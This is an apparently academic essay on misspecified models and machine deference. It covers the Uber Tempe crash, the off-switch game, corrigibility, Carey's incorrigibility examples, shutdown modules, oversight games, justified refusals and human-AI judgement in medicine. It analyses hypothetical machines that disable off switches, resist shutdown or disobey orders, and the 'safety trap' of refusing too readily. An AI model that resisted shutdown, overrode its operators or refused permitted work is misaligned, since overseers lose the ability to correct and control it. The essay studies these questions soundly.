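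The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you. This suggestion raises the probability that they are just good friends relative to the probability that they are having an affair. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that growing awareness, unlike new evidence, has no general rule of minimal change.

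A designer can avoid some of this by choosing a new prior that includes the added hypothesis, then updating again on all the old data. This requires the raw data, which many systems, including Kalman filters, don't keep. The designer also chose the new hypothesis because it fits the old data, so those data are a poor test of it, and the designer needs new data to check whether the enlarged model predicts better.

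### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the software had interpreted her. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

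Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. The table shows the result.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
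| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. By the time it detected an emergency, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limit. Uber had also programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases because it was concerned about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

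The crash shows how a missing hypothesis can go unnoticed while a system is running, though it is not evidence against Bayes' rule, because the NTSB describes the software in terms of classes and rules. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. For more than four seconds, it kept predicting that the pedestrian would stay put or move along the lane, but she was walking across it. Monitoring prediction errors might have caught this, but each time the software changed her class, it created a new object with no past errors to add up.

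People at Uber already knew that pedestrians might cross away from crosswalks, the hypothesis missing from the model. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber's vehicle operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing this way, and their training covered it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

Before testing resumed in December 2018, Uber's engineers changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere and to keep each object's earlier positions when its class changed. They also removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software and reported that the vehicle would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it doesn't show how much the new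 hypothesis about pedestrians contributed because the software included other changes.

A simpler system might also have prevented the death. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

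### What a passed check leaves open

Gelman and Shalizi accept that no model is safe from criticism, even if it passes every possible check. Passing a check is good evidence against an error only if the check would probably have failed had the error been there. Testing is therefore poor at ruling out rare events. A thousand runs without such an event are compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a true rate of up to 0.3%. If the event would cause a loss of 10,000 in the units of the alarm example, the average loss from it could be as high as 30 per run.

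Some errors can't be detected from the system's data, however much it collects. Suppose the object in the tracking example is actually standing still, and the sensor's readings drift by 0.1 metres each time. The readings are exactly the same as before. The first filter fails its check, so the designer adds an unknown speed. The enlarged filter then passes every check on its readings, but after 100 readings its estimate is 10 metres off, compared with about 5 for the first filter. To find the error, someone would have to look at the object or use a different sensor.

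The same can happen with a fact that the system never records. Suppose the technician tests the alarm in one run out of ten, chosen at random, and the alarm always sounds during a test. Over all runs, the alarm sounds in 91% of faulty ones and 14.5% of normal ones. The designer has given the system exactly these rates, and the system records only faults and alarms. Its model matches the process behind those records, so the model isn't misspecified in the standard sense and will fail a check only by chance.

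After an alarm, this system calculates an 11% chance of a fault and stops the machine, even during a test, when the machine should run. Its average loss over all runs is 1.78, compared with 0.98 for a system with data on when the technician was there.

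## When a machine should follow its operator's orders

The alarm system at the end of the last section shut equipment down during tests because its data did not show that a technician was there. An operator who could see the technician could have told it to carry on. By deferring to the operator, a machine can use such knowledge without anyone adding it to the model. But a machine that maximises expected utility obeys an order only if it calculates that obeying is best, and it calculates this with the model that may be wrong.

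### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine that tries to maximise its operator's utility but is unsure how the operator values a particular action. The machine can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the operator to allow it or switch the machine off.

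In an invented example, an action is worth 10 with a probability of 70% and −20 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the operator knows which case it is and never makes a mistake, asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the operator blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Let $U$ be the action's value to the operator. With an operator who never errs, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

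$$G = \min\{P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\}.$$

Here the two terms are 7 and 6, so the gain is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this to the theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, since the machine learns from the operator's decision whether $U$ is positive. The machine's probabilities do not have to be accurate. If it wrongly put the chance of the bad outcome at 2%, it would still calculate an expected gain of 0.4 from waiting.

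The result holds only if the machine treats the operator's decision as evidence. If it treated the off switch as a random event, such as a power cut that happens half the time, it would value waiting at 0.5 and act at once.

### Errors about the action and about the operator

Real operators make mistakes, so suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − $e$) − 6$e$, or 7 − 13$e$. The table compares this with the calculation of a machine that assigns a 2% probability to the bad outcome.

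| | True value (30% chance of harm) | Machine's calculation (2% chance of harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without asking | 1 | 9.4 |
| Waiting, operator never errs | 7 | 9.8 |
| Waiting, operator errs 10% of the time | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Waiting is better if the error rate is below | 46% | 4% |

When the operator errs 10% of the time, the overconfident machine acts without asking and loses 4.7 compared with waiting. It uses the operator's exact error rate, but it calculates that a vetoed action would have been harmful only 16% of the time, when the true figure is 79%.

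A machine that is right about the action can still decide correctly when its estimate of the operator's error rate is quite wrong. If the true rate is 10%, any estimate below 46% leads it to wait. The overconfident machine would wait only if it also wrongly estimated the rate at less than 4%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Their "noisily rational" operator allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now Euler's number and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 5$, the operator vetoes the good action in the example 12% of the time but allows the bad one less than 2% of the time.

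If the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from waiting is

$$G = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

$\pi(U)$ is the probability that the operator allows the action, and its slope, $\pi'$, measures how strongly the operator's choice responds to the action's value. $C$ is the event that the operator overrules what the machine would otherwise have done. The second term is what the machine would lose if the operator overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because the operator's choice depends on the action's value.

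Suppose the operator judges an action's value with a random error of standard deviation 10 and allows any action that looks positive. If the machine's belief about the value has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the gain from waiting for the operator is about 0.8. If the belief's standard deviation is 5, the gain is about −0.8, so the machine acts without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

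Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the effect of building extra doubt into a machine to make it defer to its operator. The extra doubt strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. The machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior.

In the game, the operator is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether a machine defers to its operator depends on what else it can find out, as well as on how well calibrated it is.

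### The case for disobedience

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) develops this point into a general argument against blind obedience.

In their model, the operator orders an action in every round, and the machine may follow the order or do something else. The reward for an action $a$ is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$. The operator knows the weights $\theta$, but the machine has to infer them from the orders, a task that researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The operator is noisily rational and orders action $a$ with a probability proportional to

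$$e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta}.$$

The autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward the machine earns by acting on its own estimate instead of following the order. A machine that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a machine must sometimes disobey to have a positive advantage.

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal machine's advantage over an obedient one is never negative. Rewards are linear in the weights, so an action's expected reward depends only on the posterior mean of the weights, and the optimal machine picks the best action under that mean. The ordered action is always among its options, so if the posterior is correct, its choice does at least as well on average as obeying. The optimal machine obeys every order only if the operator never errs.

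Suppose a cleaning robot has a quiet setting, worth 1 to the operator, and a fast setting, worth 0. The operator always prefers the quiet setting but presses the wrong button 20% of the time. An obedient robot earns 0.8 per round on average. A second robot starts with no information about which setting the operator prefers. Each round, it chooses the setting ordered most often so far, counting the latest order, and follows the latest order if there is a tie. It has no average advantage over the obedient robot in the first two rounds. Its advantage is about 0.10 in the third round and 0.19 by the eleventh, close to the maximum of 0.2. It still follows about 80% of orders, but most of those it ignores are mistakes.

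The same happens with any method whose estimate of the weights converges on the truth. The advantage approaches its maximum, and the machine ends up obeying only optimal orders. The maximum is larger when the operator is less reliable, but the machine takes longer to approach it because the orders are poorer evidence about the weights.

Milli and colleagues checked this in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, drawing the weights and features at random from normal distributions. They set $\beta$ to 2, so the operator was about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another whose reward was 2 lower. A machine that used the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights earned more reward than an obedient machine, and it obeyed less as it learned.

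### Wrong models of the operator

The theorem assumes a correct model of the operator. Milli and colleagues examined two ways the model can be wrong, one of which is much more harmful than the other.

A machine that uses maximum likelihood chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how often the operator errs, as long as the operator is noisily rational. The probability of an order depends only on $\theta/\beta$, so assuming twice the true $\beta$ doubles every estimated weight and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

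The optimal machine lacks this protection because it also uses a prior. Suppose the cleaning robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the operator prefers the quiet setting, and the first order is for the fast one. If the robot assumes that the operator errs 20% of the time, the odds after the order are still 2.25 to 1 for quiet, and it disobeys. If it assumes 5%, the odds are about 2 to 1 for fast, and it obeys. A robot using maximum likelihood would obey in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best, and they count this early obedience as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood to the optimal method.

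Leaving out a feature that the operator cares about does more harm than including an irrelevant one. In the simulations, a machine with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative. Extra, irrelevant features made the machine more obedient, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

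In the cleaning example, suppose that the operator wants the fast setting in the 30% of rounds before visitors arrive, and now errs only 5% of the time. The robot's model has no feature for visitors. An obedient robot earns 0.95 per round. A robot that follows the majority of past orders settles on the quiet setting and earns 0.70, so its autonomy advantage is −0.25. Orders for the fast setting come in 32% of rounds. If the robot estimates the operator's error rate from these orders, it cannot distinguish mistakes from orders given for a reason that its model lacks, so it gets 32% and calculates that disobeying earns an extra 0.32 per round.

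Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The machine always obeys during a trial period, and for each order it calculates what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. A machine using maximum likelihood should nearly always have obeyed, because some set of weights can usually explain a single order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it always obeys from then on. With a trial period of ten orders, this machine did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

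The test can fail to detect a wrong model, which follows from a theorem in the same paper. With ten randomly drawn actions and at least nine features, every action is best for some set of weights, so the machine can explain any order and passes the test. With a single feature, only the two actions at the extremes can be best, and the test works well. The cleaning robot would also pass, since each of its two settings is best for some operator, and it would then start to disobey.

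### Learning from an unreliable expert

A machine may also learn by watching the operator work. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that sees an expert's results but not the expert's actions. If the learner wrongly assumes that the expert always takes the best action, its model is misspecified. By Berk's theorem, its posterior then converges on the hypothesis under which the best action would produce results closest to the expert's.

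When the error rate is small, the learner usually still finds the true hypothesis but takes longer to do so. Past a threshold, it becomes what Jarne Ornia and colleagues call "confidently wrong". They describe the threshold for an adversary who mixes misleading results with genuine ones, but ordinary mistakes can have the same effect.

In an invented example, action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 2 succeeds 30% of the time under hypothesis A, which is true. Under hypothesis B, action 1 would succeed 20% of the time and action 2 would succeed 60% of the time. The expert takes action 1 in three rounds out of four and action 2 by mistake in the rest, so 75% of its attempts succeed. A learner that trusts the expert to always take the better action expects a success rate of 90% under A and 60% under B, and 75% is closer to 60% in KL divergence. After a hundred results, the odds are typically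 about 70 to 1 in favour of B. If the learner relies only on the expert, it then takes action 2 and succeeds 30% of the time, compared with the expert's 75%. The same failure occurs whenever the expert's error rate is above about 21%.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that the learner should hold beliefs about both the expert's habits and the world, and update them together. In the example, no mixture of actions could succeed 75% of the time under B, so the learner would conclude that A is true and that the expert errs in a quarter of rounds. The method assumes that the expert's habits stay fixed and that the expert cannot invent results. The exact update is generally too hard to compute, so the learner must approximate it.

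The learner could also choose in each round between the expert's result and its own, picking whichever it expected to reveal more about the best action. In one simulation, the best action had the same distribution of results in all 500 possible worlds, so the expert's results contained no information about which action to take, and the learner consistently chose its own.

### Carey's objection

The off-switch and obedience theorems both need the machine to have a correct posterior over what the operator values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch exists for cases in which something has gone wrong, possibly including that posterior. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.)

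In Carey's main example, a machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The operator knows which. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine values the risky route at 2 or 54 instead. Both values are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky route whatever the operator orders. In 5% of all cases, the machine is faulty and the risky route is worth −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the average outcome is a loss even if the operator always gives the right order.

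Carey then lets the operator order a shutdown partway along the risky route. This doesn't help because the faulty machine calculates that it will gain by continuing. If designers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the operator can order the safe route and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

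Hard-coding fails if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the operator could stop it. Designers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a working machine would shut down too. They could instead set the reward equal to the expected reward from continuing, so that the two options are worth the same. This works if avoiding the shutdown point slightly reduces the machine's reward, but not if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

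Milli and colleagues' test does not solve the problem either. Carey describes a machine that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial period, then carries out the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the machine would never shut down again.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the machine and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The machine should also have no incentive to remove the module, even if the machine's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not supply one.

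If the machine always waits for the operator, each mistaken veto causes a loss that a better-informed machine could have avoided. Suppose the designer of the machine in the off-switch example doesn't know whether the chance of harm is 2% or 30%, and the operator errs 10% of the time. Always waiting loses about 0.6 per decision if 2% is right and gains 4.7 if 30% is right, so it is the better policy if the designer gives the higher figure a probability of more than about 12%. The machine can't make this comparison because it treats the 2% figure as certain.

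Carey disagrees with Milli and colleagues less than their theorems suggest. Carey's defense of obedience covers only the order to shut down, while Milli and colleagues' argument covers all orders. Milli and colleagues also conclude that, for now, designers should make machines err on the side of obedience. Their case for disobedience is strongest when the machine has a long record of checked decisions and its operator is known to be unreliable.

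### Guarantees that do not rest on learned values

Deference can lead to worse decisions even when the operator never errs, if the machine knows something that the operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. Only the operator knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

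| Operating system | Value of running code for version 1.0 | Value of running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the operator should allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns an average of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run code for version 1.0 without asking and ask about the rest, which earns 1.75. If the assistant could tell the operator which code it has, the operator could make every decision and earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the operator knows everything the machine knows, and never needs to defer if the machine knows everything the operator knows. Between these extremes, giving the operator more information can make the machine defer less.

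When an assistant asks the operator about only some code, the request itself gives the operator information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this as a game in which asking and overseeing both carry penalties. The operator can infer risk from a request if the machine asks only in risky situations, but learns nothing from being asked if the machine asks every time.

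Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, accepts the drawbacks of always asking. He gives the machine five scores, for deferring to the operator, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on the safety scores are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. For example, if waiting scores 1 for deference, acting without approval scores −1, and the deference score has a weight of 100, then acting without approval loses 200 points compared with waiting. A task worth between −20 and 20 can make up at most 40 of them.

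In the single-round game, Nayebi's machine always waits for the operator, whatever it believes about the task and however unreliable the operator is. If the machine has to learn the scores, this still holds approximately, and the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most proportional to the errors in its scores and its planning. This bound would not help Carey's machine that confuses two actions, because its error is large.

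Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many rounds, but only under very restrictive conditions. Each safety margin must exceed a quantity that grows with the weight the machine gives to future rounds. These inequalities can hold only if the machine gives each round less than an eleventh of the weight of the one before. A machine that discounts the future so heavily could hardly plan a long task, so the single-round result is more useful.

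An obedient machine can still do harm. In the off-switch example, waiting for an operator who errs 60% of the time is worth −0.8, less than switching off. Nayebi proves that neither deference nor benefit to the operator guarantees the other. To show that his machine is beneficial, he has to assume that the operator stops it whenever, given what the operator knows, stopping is better in expectation, and that switching it off does no harm on average.

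Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave the trained machine unchanged and add a layer that decides when the machine asks the human. In each round, the machine either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can intervene only if the machine asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, whenever the machine gains by asking less, the human is no worse off.

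The main condition is that whenever either side changes its behaviour, its gain equals the change in a single shared quantity. The human's total also has a part that depends only on how the machine behaves, so a second condition is that asking is a burden, which keeps this part from falling when the machine asks less. Designers must choose the game's penalties so that both conditions hold. The guarantee therefore covers the human's interests only as the designers have written them into the game, and a harm that they left out could still grow as the machine asks less.

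### Justified refusals

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines should openly refuse certain orders and always give their reasons, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others.

| Can the user override the refusal? | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| No | The task is impossible, or it endangers other people or the surroundings |
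| Yes | The task endangers the user, or it is unethical, antisocial or illegal |
| In an emergency | The task would damage the machine or be inefficient |

A user who overrides a refusal takes on the liability. The reason for the first row is that bystanders have not agreed to the risk. But a wrong model could also do the most damage there, since the machine judges the danger and nobody can correct it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) suggests limiting a machine's freedom to disobey according to its level of autonomy, which would at least keep simple machines from overruling people on complicated matters.

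A machine can also refuse too readily. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human who gives instructions and an assistant that may refuse them to prevent harm. One possible result is a "safety trap", in which the assistant always avoids harm but never achieves what the human wanted.

In the off-switch example, a machine that wrongly refuses to act loses 10, and the operator can try again or do the job by hand. A machine that wrongly refuses to stop loses 20, and in a real case the operator might not get another chance. This favours letting machines question orders to act much more freely than orders to stop. But stopping can be unsafe too, as when a car is in the middle of a motorway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this by requiring a machine to shut down on request only in specified circumstances. Someone then has to specify those circumstances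 correctly, and the machine has to recognise them.

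## What the operator knows and the model does not

Letting an operator overrule a machine helps only if the operator knows something useful that the machine's model leaves out, and can recognise when it matters. There is good evidence, most of it from medicine, that experts can add information to an algorithm's predictions. But there is also good evidence that people are bad at combining their own judgement with a machine's.

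### Broken legs

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then a doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula, even if it usually predicts better than people do.

A broken leg is unmodelled information, like the technician's test of the alarm. The designer could add a variable for broken legs, but countless other facts would also keep someone at home, and most are too rare for the designer to estimate their effects from the data.

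Meehl accepted that people should override a formula in such cases, but he warned that they find such exceptions too often. In 1989 he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they make more wrong changes than right ones. Almost every case has something unusual about it, so it is easy to mistake an ordinary case for an exception.

In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time overall. In 5% of cases the operator knows a decisive fact that the model lacks.

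| Type of case | Share of cases | Model is right | Operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator knows a decisive fact | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 93.7% | 75% |

If the operator takes over only when there is a decisive fact, accuracy rises from 90% to 93.75%. If the operator also takes over some ordinary cases, more or less at random, each of those takeovers lowers the expected number of correct decisions by about 0.19, while each justified takeover raises it by 0.75. Four unnecessary takeovers therefore cancel one justified one, and the gain disappears once the operator takes over about 21% of ordinary cases. The operator might not notice, because three quarters of the unnecessary takeovers still end in the right decision.

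One remedy is to let operators take over only when they can name the fact the model lacks. Suppose this rule made operators miss a fifth of the decisive facts but cut unnecessary takeovers to 2% of ordinary cases. Accuracy would be about 92.6%, so the rule would preserve most of the gain.

### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

A doctor who can reliably distinguish sick from healthy patients with identical records must be using something that the records leave out. But few patients have identical records. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. If $X$ is the information available to the algorithms and $Y$ is the outcome, a group $S$ qualifies if every algorithm $f$ in the class satisfies

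$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

for some small $\alpha$. This means that within the group, the algorithm's predictions hardly rise and fall with the outcome. The test is whether the expert's prediction $\hat{Y}$ still does.

Alur and colleagues prove that if the expert's answer $\hat{Y}$ is correlated with the outcome $Y$ within the group, predictions based on that answer have a lower average squared error there than any algorithm in the class, by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$. Suppose half the patients in a group are sick, and a doctor correctly classifies 70% of the sick and 70% of the healthy. The covariance is then 0.10, and if $\alpha$ is zero, the doctor's answers lower the squared error by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

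They applied the test to eight leading algorithms from a public competition and 500 chest X-rays. A majority vote of five radiologists determined which X-rays showed a partly or fully collapsed lung, and three other radiologists competed with the algorithms. Over all 500 X-rays, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better. But every algorithm diagnosed a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, so the algorithms were wrong about every patient in this group whose lung was sound. The three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of those patients, while detecting 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the real collapses.

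These percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. The algorithms were therefore right 106 times, and the radiologists 107, 97 and 107 times. A hospital that considered both kinds of error equally bad would gain almost nothing by handing these cases to a radiologist. The radiologists' answers are still informative. When the first radiologist diagnosed a collapse, the patient had one 79% of the time, compared with 49% when they saw none. This difference would be useful if, for example, a treatment were worthwhile only above a 60% chance of a collapse.

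The radiologists and the algorithms saw only the X-rays, so the radiologists' advantage came from reading the images differently, not from outside facts. Other radiologists decided which answers were correct, so habits common to the profession may have counted in their favour.

In another of their tests, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph. But the people's guesses helped predict the outcome among photographs that simple decision trees could not usefully tell apart.

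### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Emergency room doctors can examine the patient as well as the record, so they are more likely to have information the model lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The standard risk score for these patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse.

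The doctors admitted 86% of the patients to hospital, but only about 42% of patients had an urgent procedure, died within 30 days, or were sent home and returned within 30 days. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 80% of patients, including 98% of those who had one of these outcomes. The doctors admitted 99% of those patients.

The researchers used most of the data to sort patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Among the other 724 patients, the doctors' decisions to admit were still correlated with the outcomes within these groups, so the doctors had information that the trees could not extract from the score and its inputs. But adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

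The information may be more valuable if the hospital asks for it selectively. One rule consulted the doctor in only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, while doctors admitted 77.0%. It also missed 2.6% of the patients who did need admission, while the limit in clinical guidelines is about 1%.

A weakness of this evidence is that an urgent procedure in hospital counts as a sign that the doctor was right to admit the patient, but patients have to be in hospital to have one there. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and because the data include patients who were sent home and came back.

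### Counting the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether radiologists benefit from an AI's predictions and from contextual information the AI lacks. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists could therefore use facts from outside the model, but they had trouble combining their own judgement with the AI's.

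Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as statistically independent of what the radiologists already knew. They conclude that, unless training or better design can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The trial took place in the first half of 2022, according to its registration (Agarwal, 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*), so the result may not hold for radiologists working with newer AI.

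Correlation neglect is treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose that a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of a disease by four, and that an AI reports the same factor because it detected the same shadow. Starting from even odds, the correct answer is 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who counts the AI's report as new evidence gets 16 to 1, or 94%. Giving the report half weight, as a learning rate of 0.5 would, gets 8 to 1, or 89%. The lower weight partly corrects the double counting here, but if the AI had found independent evidence, 16 to 1 would have been correct and the lower weight would have understated the odds.

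### The value of a second opinion

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when such mistakes outweigh the benefit of advice. They define the value $v(S)$ of a signal $S$ as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using it. If $H$ is the human's information and $A$ is the AI's signal, the marginal value of the AI is

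$$v(A \mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H).$$

Good's theorem implies that this is never negative. But people may not use the signal well, so the actual benefit of the advice is

$$v(A \mid H) - \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty measures how far the person's decisions are from the best possible use of both signals. This holds for squared error and log loss, among others. Advice does harm if the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

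The value an AI adds to a person's judgement can be much larger or smaller than its value when used alone. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. If the AI merely reproduces the doctor's judgement, the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who wrongly assumes the errors are independent still calculates 83.1%.

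Amin and colleagues study cases in between by imagining a large pool of equally informative cues about an unknown quantity. The human and the AI each average the cues they have, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The human knows how accurate each average is but treats the two averages as independent.

Suppose the human has 100 cues, and the prior is worth another 100. Without advice, the human's average squared error is 0.500. The table gives the error for three AIs of increasing ability.

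| | AI with 20 cues | AI with 80 cues | AI with 125 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.833 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Human with AI, 20% overlap | 0.471 | 0.398 | 0.355 |
| Human with AI, 60% overlap | 0.504 | 0.480 | 0.450 |
| Human with AI, 80% overlap | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.497 |

With 20% overlap, the human does best with advice from any of the three AIs. With 60% overlap, advice from the weakest AI makes the human slightly worse, the middle AI and the human do better together than either does alone, and the strongest AI does better without the human. With 80% overlap, the combination is never best, so the decision should go to the AI if it has more than 100 cues and to the human otherwise.

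The weakest AI at 60% overlap has eight cues that the human lacks. But the AI reports only an average of old and new cues, so even an ideal user could extract the equivalent of at most about 3.4 new cues. That information would lower the error by 0.0085, but double counting raises it by 0.0126.

More generally, if each side's information is measured by its precision $\tau$, the inverse of its variance, advice helps this human only if

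$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the precision of the prior. With an overlap below one half, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. In the example, complementarity is possible only if the overlap is below 75%.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap in a given field should stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as AI systems draw on the same pool of information. From this they conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people keep making the same mistake. I think this is too strong, even within their model, because an AI can improve only until it has used every cue it can access. Suppose the AI can access only 100 cues and the human has 20 of them. Even when the AI uses all 100, it has an error of 0.500 on its own, while the human with its advice has an error of 0.378. Automation would then never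 be the best choice, unless new sensors or records gave the AI access to more of what the human knows.

The framework suggests training AI to predict what people miss and showing them its new information separately from what they already know. But Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real occupations to future work. They also assume a person who gives the AI's signal its full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it too little.

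### Working with a 93% reliable aid

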